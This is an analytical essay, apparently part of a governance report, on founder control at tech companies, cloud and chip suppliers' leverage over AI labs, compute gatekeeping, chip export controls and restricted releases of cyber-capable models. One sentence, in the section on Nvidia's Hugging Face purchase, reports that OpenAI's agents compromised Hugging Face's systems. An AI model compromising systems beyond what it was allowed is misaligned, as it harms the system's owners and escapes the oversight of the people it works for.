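After the correction, support for the two data proposals is close to the 36% at Microsoft, which has no controlling founder. So the founders' votes explain most of the gap between the companies. But every AI proposal in the table would have failed even without the founders' votes. Shareholders other than the founders gave much more support to proposals for equal voting, which won an estimated 85% of their votes at Meta and 96% at Alphabet.

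Founder votes also protected a director at Meta. John Elkann attended less than 75% of board and committee meetings in 2025. He was re-elected with 82.7% of the vote, but his support was only 44.6% excluding Zuckerberg's votes.

The proposals covered privacy, misinformation, water and the duties of a board committee. None addressed who could halt a dangerous model, so the votes reveal little about how investors would judge a decision to delay one. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* credits one proposal, from the United Church of Canada's pension plan, with some influence. The plan wanted AI oversight written into the audit committee's charter, and Alphabet cited its new Risk and Compliance Committee when it opposed the proposal. But the board had created that committee eight months before the vote and may have done so for other reasons.

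### The case for founder control

Founders usually defend supervoting stock as a way to plan for the long term. Outside investors may sell their shares after a bad quarter, but they cannot remove a founder who holds most of the votes. Alphabet's "Other Bets", which include the driverless-car company Waymo, lost $7.5 billion in 2025 on revenue of $1.5 billion, and the founders' control makes it easier to keep funding them. The same control would help a founder who wanted to delay the release of a profitable AI model for a year.

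Tian (2026), in *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, written with Jeffrey Sonnenfeld of Yale, responds to the main academic objection to founders selling most of their shares but keeping the votes. Critics of the practice cite Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means, who warned in 1932 that separating ownership from control would leave managers unsupervised. Tian replies that Berle and Means were worried about companies with so many small shareholders that none could restrain a hired manager, which a founder with most of the votes can do.

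This argument fits Alphabet better than Meta or SpaceX. Page and Brin can supervise Pichai, who does not control the votes. Zuckerberg and Musk control the votes at their companies and are also the chief executives, so nobody can dismiss them without their consent. Microsoft and Amazon have the problem that Berle and Means described, but their directors can at least fire the chief executive without his consent.

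Founder control also makes it clear who is responsible. If SpaceXAI releases a dangerous model, Musk cannot plausibly blame a committee. This clarity is useful to regulators, courts and the press, but much less so to SpaceX's other shareholders, who cannot vote him out and need 3% of the shares to sue on the company's behalf.

### The case against it

The main objection to founder control is that nobody inside the company can stop a founder who is wrong. Musk's earlier decisions about xAI are a warning. The company dropped its public benefit status without announcing it, then became part of SpaceX in a deal between two businesses he controlled. Safety staff can try to persuade the founder, but they have no higher authority to appeal to if they fail.

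Investors could in theory refuse to buy the shares. Whitehead points out that Nasdaq's new "fast entry" rule weakens this check, because a very large company can now join the Nasdaq-100 index after 15 trading days instead of three months. Funds that track the index must then buy the shares, whatever their managers think of the founder's powers.

Research on supervoting companies gives some support for founder control early on and less later. Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2010), in *Extreme Governance*, found that American companies with two classes of shares were worth more when insiders were entitled to a larger part of the profits, and less when insiders held more of the votes. Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009), in *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies*, found that chief executives earned more and companies made worse acquisitions when the gap between insiders' votes and their ownership was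 wider. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, found that dual-class companies tended to be worth more than similar single-class companies when they listed, but that the advantage faded over the following years.

These studies measure shareholder value, not safety. They also describe averages, which Alphabet and Meta have beaten by a wide margin. But their findings on timing matter for AI, because a founder's judgement may suit a young company but no longer suit it once the technology or the founder changes.

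Many investors therefore want supervoting rights to expire. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* suggests phasing them out within seven years, or another period the board can justify. An expiry date would also help with succession, because shareholders would know when they would regain the power to choose who runs the company. Without one, control depends on when a founder sells, retires or dies, and on who receives the shares. Anthropic's founders will lose their special share if fewer than three of them are left, while SpaceX's Class B holders keep their right to elect most of the board until no Class B shares remain.

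## Measuring the power of cloud and chip suppliers

Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board in November 2023, but its offer of jobs and computing power to OpenAI's staff helped reverse the board's firing of Sam Altman within days. Voting rights are therefore a poor measure of a supplier's power. Better measures are what the lab would lose if the supplier withdrew, how long the lab would need to find a replacement, and how much the lab would still owe if it ended the relationship itself.

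### Eight channels of influence

| Channel | What it gives the supplier | What to look up |
|---|---|---|
| Equity | A share of the profits, and often votes | The percentage owned, and whether the shares vote |
| Convertible notes | A loan that can turn into shares | The stake after full conversion, and any cap on it |
| Compute commitments | Guaranteed income over years, often whether or not the lab uses the capacity | The amount, the length and the grounds for cancelling |
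| Exclusivity | The right to be the lab's only cloud or only reseller | Which products it covers, and when it ends |
| Licences | The right to use the lab's models, sometimes with copies of them | Whether the lab can suspend the licence for safety |
| Revenue sharing | A percentage of the lab's sales | The rate, the cap and the end date |
| Distribution | A position between the lab and its customers | The share of sales it handles, and its commission |
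| Observer seats and consent rights | Inside information, or a veto over some decisions | What the observer may see, and which decisions need consent |

A supplier often uses several channels at once. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, published in the Harvard Law Review, uses the word "superstakeholders" for suppliers and employees who also hold large claims on a lab's future profits. It argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected their missions from ordinary shareholders but not from superstakeholders, who are hard to replace. The argument is persuasive for cloud providers. When a lab trains a larger model, a cloud provider that owns part of the lab can sell it more computing, and the provider's stake in the lab may also rise in value.

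### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and has put in more than $13 billion in total. The two companies have since rewritten their agreement several times, each time giving OpenAI more freedom to use other suppliers.

| Period | Cloud computing | Licence to OpenAI's technology | AGI and revenue sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2024 | Microsoft's Azure is OpenAI's only cloud | Exclusive, until AGI | OpenAI alone decides when it has reached AGI |
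| January 2025 | Microsoft may match any rival's offer of new capacity | No change | No change |
| October 2025 | Microsoft loses that right; OpenAI agrees to buy another $250 billion of Azure services | Covers models and products until 2032, including those built after AGI | An expert panel must verify AGI; OpenAI shares revenue until then |
| April 2026 | OpenAI may sell all its products on any cloud, normally after launching on Azure | Non-exclusive, until 2032 | OpenAI shares revenue until 2030 regardless of AGI, up to a cap; Microsoft stops sharing its own |

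The April 2026 terms were still in force at the end of November, according to *Microsoft Aktie* (2026), a German stock market report.

OpenAI's nonprofit lost a power over Microsoft when it could no longer declare AGI on its own. Fortune (2025) explains that a declaration could have ended or changed Microsoft's rights, and that Microsoft reportedly worried OpenAI would make one too early. The nonprofit's directors therefore had a way to end their largest investor's rights. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel would have to verify any declaration, but it named no members and described no test.

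Six months later, the question had lost most of its commercial importance. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) published in April, declaring AGI would neither end Microsoft's licence to models and products nor stop OpenAI's payments. The announcement did not mention the panel or Microsoft's separate rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods. Under the 2025 terms, those rights last until the panel verifies AGI or until 2030, whichever comes first.

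Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models also matters for safety. In 2025 it covered model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the code for running them. The published terms call for "appropriate safety guardrails" on models built after AGI, but they don't include a rule on whether Microsoft would have to stop using a model if OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee halted its release. A lab that licenses its weights should require this in the contract, since otherwise it may not be able to stop the use of every copy.

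Exclusivity gave Microsoft power over OpenAI's other partnerships. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, the two companies renegotiated in 2026 because OpenAI wanted to sell through Amazon's cloud, and Microsoft thought this might breach their contract. Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI* reports that by the end of July Amazon had completed a $50 billion investment in OpenAI for a stake of about 5%.

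Microsoft's observer seat at OpenAI was less useful to it than OpenAI's need for its consent. Microsoft gained the non-voting seat after the 2023 crisis and gave it up in July 2024. Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre* reports that OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 followed almost a year of difficult negotiations with Microsoft, which came out of them with a 27% stake and the licence to 2032.

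### Amazon and Google's shares in Anthropic

In a filing before its listing, Anthropic projected that Amazon would own 14.7% of its shares and Google 13.7%. At the offering price of $83, The Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026) values these stakes at about $159 billion and $149 billion. It also gives lower percentages, close to 11% and 10%, because it counts shares that Anthropic has promised to staff and others but not yet issued.

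Amazon reports owning less than 15% of Anthropic, but it also holds convertible notes. If all of them turned into shares, it would own about 23.8%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Amazon keeps some of its investment as notes because it chose not to waive a cap on its ownership. Together, its shares and notes give it most of the benefit of the larger stake.

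*Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors) notes that Amazon's filings describe a further source of money for Anthropic, a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon meets targets for delivering computing capacity and closes 30 months after the listing. In April 2026, Google promised Anthropic up to $40 billion. Nolan (2026) reports that it paid $10 billion immediately and made the other $30 billion conditional on milestones. Whoever sets and judges such milestones can influence a lab's plans without attending a board meeting, so directors should know exactly what the milestones require.

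All of Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic are Class N, which normally carry no vote. This stops two companies that sell computing to Anthropic and compete with it from voting for its directors. It probably suits Amazon and Google too. American law requires buyers to notify the antitrust agencies before acquiring large blocks of voting shares, but generally exempts non-voting shares, and regulators find it harder to show that an investor without votes controls a company.

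Amazon and Google still have some power as shareholders. Delaware law gives a class of shares its own vote on charter amendments that would harm its rights. Amazon holds 33.9% of the Class N shares and Google 31.6%, so their combined 65.5% could decide such a vote. They can also sell their shares, and a large sale could lower the share price, on which employees' pay partly depends. Amazon's 1.92 billion shares are almost twice the 980 million that Anthropic offered to the public.

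### Anthropic's compute commitments

Anthropic's suppliers have a stronger hold on the company through their contracts than through their shares. According to Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a draft prospectus showed that the company had committed to spend at least $111.1 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31.4 billion with Microsoft. Zvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that put all the cloud contracts in the draft at around $450 billion over seven to ten years. The three companies' combined $252.5 billion was therefore about 56% of the total.

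If Anthropic bought only $90 billion of services from Google by July 2033, it would still have to pay the remaining $21.1 billion. Spread evenly over their terms, the contracts commit Anthropic to paying about $15 billion a year to Google, $11 billion to Amazon and $5 billion to Microsoft. Together, these payments equal a little under half of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

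The public prospectus of 26 October raised some of these figures. It put Google at up to $114.5 billion and SpaceXAI at up to $120.5 billion. Mint gives a total of more than $475 billion for computing capacity. Subtracting those two amounts, Amazon's $110 billion, and the $86 billion for two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda, leaves about $45 billion for Microsoft. The three largest cloud providers' share is therefore about 57%, almost the same as in the draft.

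The press has also reported much larger totals. They differ mainly in whether they include leased chips and spending that Anthropic can still avoid.

| Reported total | What it includes |
|---|---|
| About $450 billion | Cloud contracts in the September draft |
| More than $475 billion | Contracts for computing capacity in the October prospectus |
| At least $518 billion | Six partners in the September draft, including $161.2 billion of equipment leases involving Broadcom and $20 billion of capacity from AMD |
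| About $637 billion | The $475 billion in the October prospectus plus the Broadcom leases |
| $750 billion to $807 billion | The same contracts plus further chips and capacity that Anthropic may take |
| About $900.9 billion | All purchase commitments and leases for computing and infrastructure in the amended filing of 10 November |

The $637 billion comes from Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026), which added up the contracts with named suppliers. The $807 billion is MarketWatch's estimate. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warns against treating that estimate as a fixed debt, because it combines contracts on different terms. The $170 billion gap appears to be mostly options on more of Google's chips, with AMD accounting for about $20 billion.

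The draft prospectus described about 80% of the $518 billion as non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. That matches the contracts with Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom, which total $413.7 billion. Most of the rest was for a rival lab, Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI. Either side can cancel that contract with 90 days' notice, so it puts less strain on Anthropic's finances but is a less secure source of computing. Broadcom can end its leases only if there is a default.

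Anthropic also depends on Google beyond their direct contract, because the Broadcom leases supply it with TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs with Broadcom. Together, the Google contract and the Broadcom leases make up about 43% of the $637 billion. A board that listed Google and Broadcom as independent suppliers would underestimate the company's dependence on one chip design.

According to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic Sets $70 to $78 IPO Price Range*, the amended filing showed that $70.7 billion of the commitments fell due within 12 months of 30 September. This is the most useful figure for judging short-term pressure. Anthropic's revenue in the quarter to that date was about $17 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate. The company could pay from its cash and the proceeds of the listing, but in a long pause it would owe the same amount while earning less.

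### Nvidia and circular financing

Nvidia sells chips to AI labs and cloud providers, and also invests in the labs. In November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion. Anthropic in turn agreed to buy $30 billion of Nvidia-powered computing from Microsoft. tportal's *Novi moćan AI savez* quotes, in Croatian, a video in which Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said, "We are increasingly going to be customers of each other".

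In a deal like this, the money can move in a circle:

1. Nvidia and Microsoft buy shares in Anthropic.
2. Anthropic pays Microsoft for computing.
3. Microsoft pays Nvidia for chips.
4. Both investors report sales, and a gain if Anthropic's valuation has risen.

Critics see a risk that suppliers are paying for their own sales and making demand look stronger than it is. One test is to divide a supplier's investment by the purchases the lab has promised in return, which gives the largest share of those purchases that the investment could fund.

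| Investor | Investment promised | Anthropic's purchases | Largest share the investment could fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, April 2026 | $25 billion | $110 billion | 23% |
| Google, April 2026 | $40 billion | $111.1 billion | 36% |
| Microsoft and Nvidia, November 2025 | $15 billion | $30 billion | 50% |

Most of the money for the Amazon and Google contracts must therefore come from elsewhere. By June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion from investors and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, and customers paid for most of its computing. Anthropic receives and uses real computing, so the circular flow of money does not show that the sales are fake.

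The suppliers' sales and the value of their investments depend on the same companies. If Anthropic's revenue fell short of expectations, its suppliers could lose a customer and write down their shares in Anthropic at the same time. Some suppliers have also taken on its debts. A company set up to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic has borrowed about $35 billion, and capefearadvisors found that Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of it.

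These ties are growing. Google, Microsoft and five chip companies (Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company) agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting shares alongside the listing. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia have each invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. An investor in two rival labs may learn about both, so each lab's board should ask what information its investors receive and who inside those companies can see it.

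Nvidia's greatest power comes from deciding who gets scarce chips. *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* (Kirkwood, 2025) cites a Bloomberg report that Nvidia acknowledged giving priority to customers it thinks will use the chips quickly. A lab that slowed down for safety could lose priority under such a rule, even if nobody at Nvidia wanted to punish it.

### What competition authorities have found

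Staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) examined the Microsoft–OpenAI, Amazon–Anthropic and Google–Anthropic partnerships using documents the companies had to provide. Their January 2025 report found that the cloud providers had obtained significant equity and certain revenue-sharing rights. The providers also had varying rights to be consulted, to control some decisions or to limit the labs' use of competitors. The labs had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services.

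The FTC staff found that the partnerships could make it harder for other developers to get computing and skilled engineers, raise a lab's costs of switching clouds, and give providers sensitive information that rivals could not obtain. The staff did not accuse any company of breaking the law. Their report is still the best official evidence that these risks exist, because the FTC could read contracts that outsiders cannot.

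Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) asked whether the partnerships counted as mergers. A partnership can count as one if it gives one company "material influence" over another, which is a lower threshold than control.

- In September 2024 the CMA decided that it could not investigate Amazon's partnership with Anthropic, because Anthropic's British business was too small.
- In November 2024 it found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic.
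- In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019, but had not since moved from influence to control.

None of these three decisions blocked a partnership, so companies can present them all as clearances. But the OpenAI decision supports the view that a supplier can steer a lab without a vote on its board. A supplier can also take over much of a lab by hiring its staff. In September 2024 the CMA treated Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff of Inflection, a smaller AI lab, as a merger, but allowed it.

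Merger law is poorly suited to judging a network of deals because regulators apply it to one deal at a time. The CMA separately counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. It worried that companies controlling essential inputs might restrict access to them to protect themselves from competition, but according to Kirkwood it had not acted on this concern by December 2025.

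Investigators in several countries have examined Nvidia. French officials raided its offices in September 2023, and France's competition authority later raised concerns about price fixing, supply restrictions and the industry's reliance on CUDA, Nvidia's programming software. Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?* reports that the US Justice Department has asked whether Nvidia offered more of its scarce AI chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and processors based on technology from Groq, a chip start-up.

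The department is also examining Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, the company whose systems OpenAI's agents compromised in July 2026. Nvidia agreed in September to pay about $12.93 billion, including up to $1 billion to retain staff, and expects to complete the deal in the first half of 2027. Hugging Face hosts more than three million AI models and has 18 million developers as users, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026). According to NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, the department is asking, among other things, whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a main channel through which developers get AI models.

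Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, promised in a blog post that Hugging Face would keep supporting other companies' chips and clouds, and that nobody would need Nvidia's chips to use it. Critics reply that Nvidia could keep this promise and still make models run best on its own hardware. The promise also doesn't bind Huang's successors, whereas a regulator's condition would. The purchase matters more to smaller developers who rely on Hugging Face to reach users than to OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to their leading models directly and through the big clouds.

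### How much suppliers depend on the labs

Microsoft earned $10 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the quarter to 30 September 2026, about 11% of its total. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that this was more than Microsoft earned from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows licences for PCs and Surface devices. OpenAI also owed Microsoft $7.2 billion in unpaid bills at the end of the quarter. A supplier in this position would hurt itself by cutting off the lab.

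Amazon and Google depend on Anthropic more for investment gains. At the offering price, Amazon's shares in Anthropic were worth about 5.7% of Amazon's market value in mid-November, and Google's were worth about 4.3% of Alphabet's. If all of Amazon's notes were converted to shares, its figure would be about 10%. These gains are unrealized until the companies sell, and every $1 drop in Anthropic's share price reduces the value of Amazon's holding by about $1.9 billion.

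OpenAI has used this dependence to bargain. When its need for computing outgrew what Microsoft could supply, it won the right to buy elsewhere and then to sell elsewhere. But the agreement that ended Microsoft's right to match rival offers also committed OpenAI to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, so OpenAI is still tied to Microsoft even though it can use other suppliers.

Anthropic has spread its purchases more widely. It runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and sells access to the models through the three largest clouds, which take a share of the revenue. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that Anthropic keeps 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, but only 66 cents after also subtracting partner fees and marketing.

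Having several suppliers also protects a lab less when none has spare capacity. Anthropic says in its prospectus that demand consistently exceeds the computing available to it. If Google stopped supplying it, Anthropic could not easily move the work to Amazon, while Google could probably rent the same chips to someone else. In a glut of chips, Google would need Anthropic's guaranteed payments more than Anthropic needed another data centre.

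## Using cloud and chip companies as gatekeepers

A supplier that can cripple a lab by withdrawing its chips could also stop it from doing something dangerous. Some researchers therefore want governments to make suppliers act as gatekeepers, checking who buys large amounts of computing power and reporting or refusing buyers who break the rules. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI and its partners, proposes four roles for cloud providers: protecting AI systems from theft, keeping records for policymakers, verifying what customers do, and acting against violations.

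### Why computing is a workable checkpoint

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) bases the case on four properties of computing:

- **It is detectable.** Training an advanced model often takes thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre that uses a lot of electricity.
- **It is excludable.** A seller can refuse to hand over a chip, whereas it is much harder to keep people from data, algorithms or trained models.
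- **It is measurable.** A provider can count chips and hours.
- **Its supply is concentrated.** A few companies dominate chip design, chip manufacturing and the lithography machines that manufacturers need.

A cloud provider can estimate the size of a training run from little more than its own billing records, without seeing the customer's data. Suppose a lab rents 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the lab might achieve 40% of that. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the run would use 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. But if the lab split the work equally among four providers, each would see less than 10²⁵ operations, and only someone who added up all four reports would know the true size.

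The checkpoint also becomes less effective as training requires less computing. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year, a model that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 370 in three years. Gatekeepers could still watch the largest runs, but smaller developers would reach today's dangerous capabilities without attracting attention. The checkpoint doesn't cover open-weight models after their release, because anyone can download the weights, and running or modifying a model takes far less computing than training it.

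Labs that own their data centres have no outside provider to check them. This affects Google, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceXAI more than Anthropic. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) suggests that large technology companies should monitor their internal use of compute and keep the same records as they would for a customer, though they would then be reporting on themselves.

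Smuggled chips are another gap. In *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Transformer that a shell company usually imports chips legally into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. According to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, the office of Senator Mike Rounds cited reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks, each with transactions worth more than $100 million.

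### Duties for cloud providers

A full scheme would give cloud providers five duties. American law now covers parts of them, mainly to keep advanced computing from China.

| Duty | In force in the United States | Proposed but not adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the customer | Chip sellers must check who uses the foreign data centres they supply | Federal proposal of 2024: cloud providers identify foreign customers. California's SB 1047: they identify anyone renting enough computing to train a covered model |
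| Notice very large training runs | Only the amount of computing supplied to companies from restricted countries counts | SB 1047: assess whether the customer intends to train a covered model |
| Keep records | Chip sellers must be able to produce the data centre's customer checks | SB 1047: keep records for seven years |
| Report to the government | Suppliers report monthly on chips sent to American-owned recipients in five countries | Federal proposal of 2024: report foreign customers who train large models that could help cyberattacks |
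| Suspend service | Foreign data centres need a licence to serve restricted companies above a set amount | SB 1047: be able to shut down a customer's models promptly |

The federal proposal, the Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024), would have made American cloud providers responsible for their foreign resellers too. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that providers would also have had to certify their customer checks every year. The department never finalized the rule, according to the policy database that holds it.

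*SB 1047* went further because it covered domestic customers. It applied to models that cost at least $100 million in computing to train. Cloud operators would have had to be able to shut down a customer's models, but the section on their duties did not say when to do so. An operator would have had to decide for itself or wait for an order from someone with legal authority. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 (Crowell & Moring, *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Bill but Leaves the Door Open*, 2024).

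The strongest rule in force took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips had been renting them in other countries' data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, now requires a licence to supply chips to a foreign data centre if the seller knows the centre will give restricted companies more than a set amount of computing power. Restricted companies are those with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau, Russia, Iran or another country under an American arms embargo.

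BIS sets the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 counts for 15,832 units, so National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 of them exceed the limit. Only 223 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips are enough to exceed it. The seller must obtain the data centre's own checks on its customers and their owners. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a violation unless the seller resolves the doubt before the sale.

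This gatekeeping system screens customers by nationality rather than by what they do. It does not require anyone to report an American lab's dangerous training run. The National Law Review also points out that the new data centre control does not cover chips installed in the United States, because those chips are not exported.

The rule may not fully survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the authority for all of it. BIS had earlier advised that export rules did not cover providing computing services, and it supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it more power. The House of Representatives passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*, but it has not become law.

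The European Union puts the main duty on the developer instead. Under its AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission when it trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ operations, about a third of the number in the example above. The Commission has also proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act to build European data centres and reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. The summary in the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) mentions no duty to verify customers or report training runs. Raconteur, a business publication, reports that the target for adopting the act is late 2027 and that the proposal does not settle whether training will face different requirements from other cloud services.

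European officials also have reason to distrust American gatekeepers. The European Commission warns in its proposal that decisions by foreign actors could disrupt services Europeans depend on. If an American cloud provider has the power to shut down a dangerous model, Washington could also order it to shut down a harmless European one.

Beyond these rules, cloud providers' checks on AI customers are largely voluntary. Providers already know who pays them and how much computing power each customer uses, and a lab's contract can let them suspend service for misuse. But a provider that is alone in adopting strict checks may lose customers to its competitors.

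### Export licences and location checks for chip makers

Chip makers can control who gets computing hardware before it reaches a data centre. Their main legal duty is to obtain export licences, under rules that have changed repeatedly. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for certain chip exports to China with case-by-case review. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) cap shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the quantity sold for use in the United States and require the final recipient to screen remote users.

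In March the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would have required American approval for AI chip exports anywhere in the world, as Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported. The narrower November rule adds a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion, but exempts recipients with American headquarters or parent companies.

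The government can't tell from a licence whether a chip reached its intended destination. According to *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026), the Chip Security Act would require chip makers to track advanced processors and to notify the government if they suspect that a prohibited user has them. The bill allows site inspections, sworn statements or electronic signals.

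The electronic method relies on the time a signal takes to travel. A trusted server at a known location sends a message to the chip, which replies with cryptographic proof of its identity. Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 500 kilometres away. A chip that is supposed to be in Kuala Lumpur but is in Shenzhen, more than 2,000 kilometres away, would need at least 20 milliseconds, and a smuggler cannot shorten that time. The chip must be online for the check to work, but a chip that stops replying gives investigators a reason to visit.

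In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Foster added that they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm it. Some independent evidence supports his view. Nvidia already sells monitoring software that can show which country a chip is in, and Transformer reports a successful demonstration of location checks on Nvidia's H100 chips.

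The bill would not let anyone switch off a smuggled chip. Foster plans to propose a way to do this in 2027, by requiring each advanced processor to verify a licence before it connects. This would enforce the rules much better, but whoever controlled the licences could also disable the chips of companies and countries that had done nothing wrong.

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to put the Chip Security Act and two other bills, none of which was yet law, in the annual defence bill. One of the other two would expand Congress's oversight of chip exports, and the second would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

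Nvidia set its own limit in November, when it told data centre operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. This restriction is weak for large sites, because an operator with 100,000 H100s could still rent 49,000 of them to Chinese companies, about 65 times the number that triggers the new federal rule.

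A chip maker also has a financial reason to check customers loosely, since every refused customer is a lost sale. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China and the surrounding region in the three months to October 2026. Jensen Huang resigned as its chief executive that November after reports about his relationship with an executive of Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer under American criminal investigation for alleged chip smuggling. Megaspeed says it complies with export law. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang 11 days later, and President Trump said he had pressed it to do so. Directors who answer to shareholders and face pressure from the president are poorly placed to decide neutrally who gets chips.

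### Restricting a dangerous model to chosen organisations

A lab can also act as a gatekeeper by limiting who may use a finished model. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit flaws in widely used software, so that they could repair those flaws before attackers found them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names 11 outside partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Fortune (2026) reported that about 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access.

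Anthropic chose the first partners itself, and said it chose companies responsible for infrastructure on which billions of people depend. This is sensible, because fixing a flaw in Microsoft's or Apple's software protects far more people than fixing one in a small company's product. But five of the 11 partners, Amazon, Broadcom, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, also supply Anthropic with computing or chips, and four of those five had already invested in it or agreed to. A competitor of CrowdStrike that was left out could reasonably ask whether it was excluded because it was less important or because it had no connection to Anthropic.

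The government soon became a second gatekeeper. In late April Anthropic proposed giving about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, which would have brought the total to about 120. White House officials objected on security grounds, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*. Some also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many users without reducing the government's own access. The National Security Agency already used the model, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, so the government was helping to decide how many others could share a service it used itself.

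On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to withdraw public access to a later model, Mythos 5, on national security grounds. Hale (2026) reports in *'Way out of line'* that Anthropic then pulled both Mythos 5 and another model, Fable 5, for all users. Two weeks later the government allowed more than 100 "trusted" American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026). Ticong (2026) reports in *White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review* that the government had cleared both models by 1 July after a security review.

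Outsiders had more legal recourse against the government than against Anthropic. Hale describes a lawsuit over the order's limits on foreign access, and a court can make an agency show that it had the authority to act. No American law sets criteria for a lab's own restricted release, so an excluded company could only ask Anthropic to reconsider or bring an antitrust claim, which would be slow and uncertain. Members of the public had even less recourse, even though their banks and hospitals might run software whose makers were not on the list.

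OpenAI restricts particular functions instead of the whole model. The public version of GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September 2026, refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI reserved the full capabilities for a small group of testers. Ordinary customers lose less because they can still use the model for everything else. The protection depends on the refusals withstanding attempts to get around them, and OpenAI still chooses who gets the unrestricted version.

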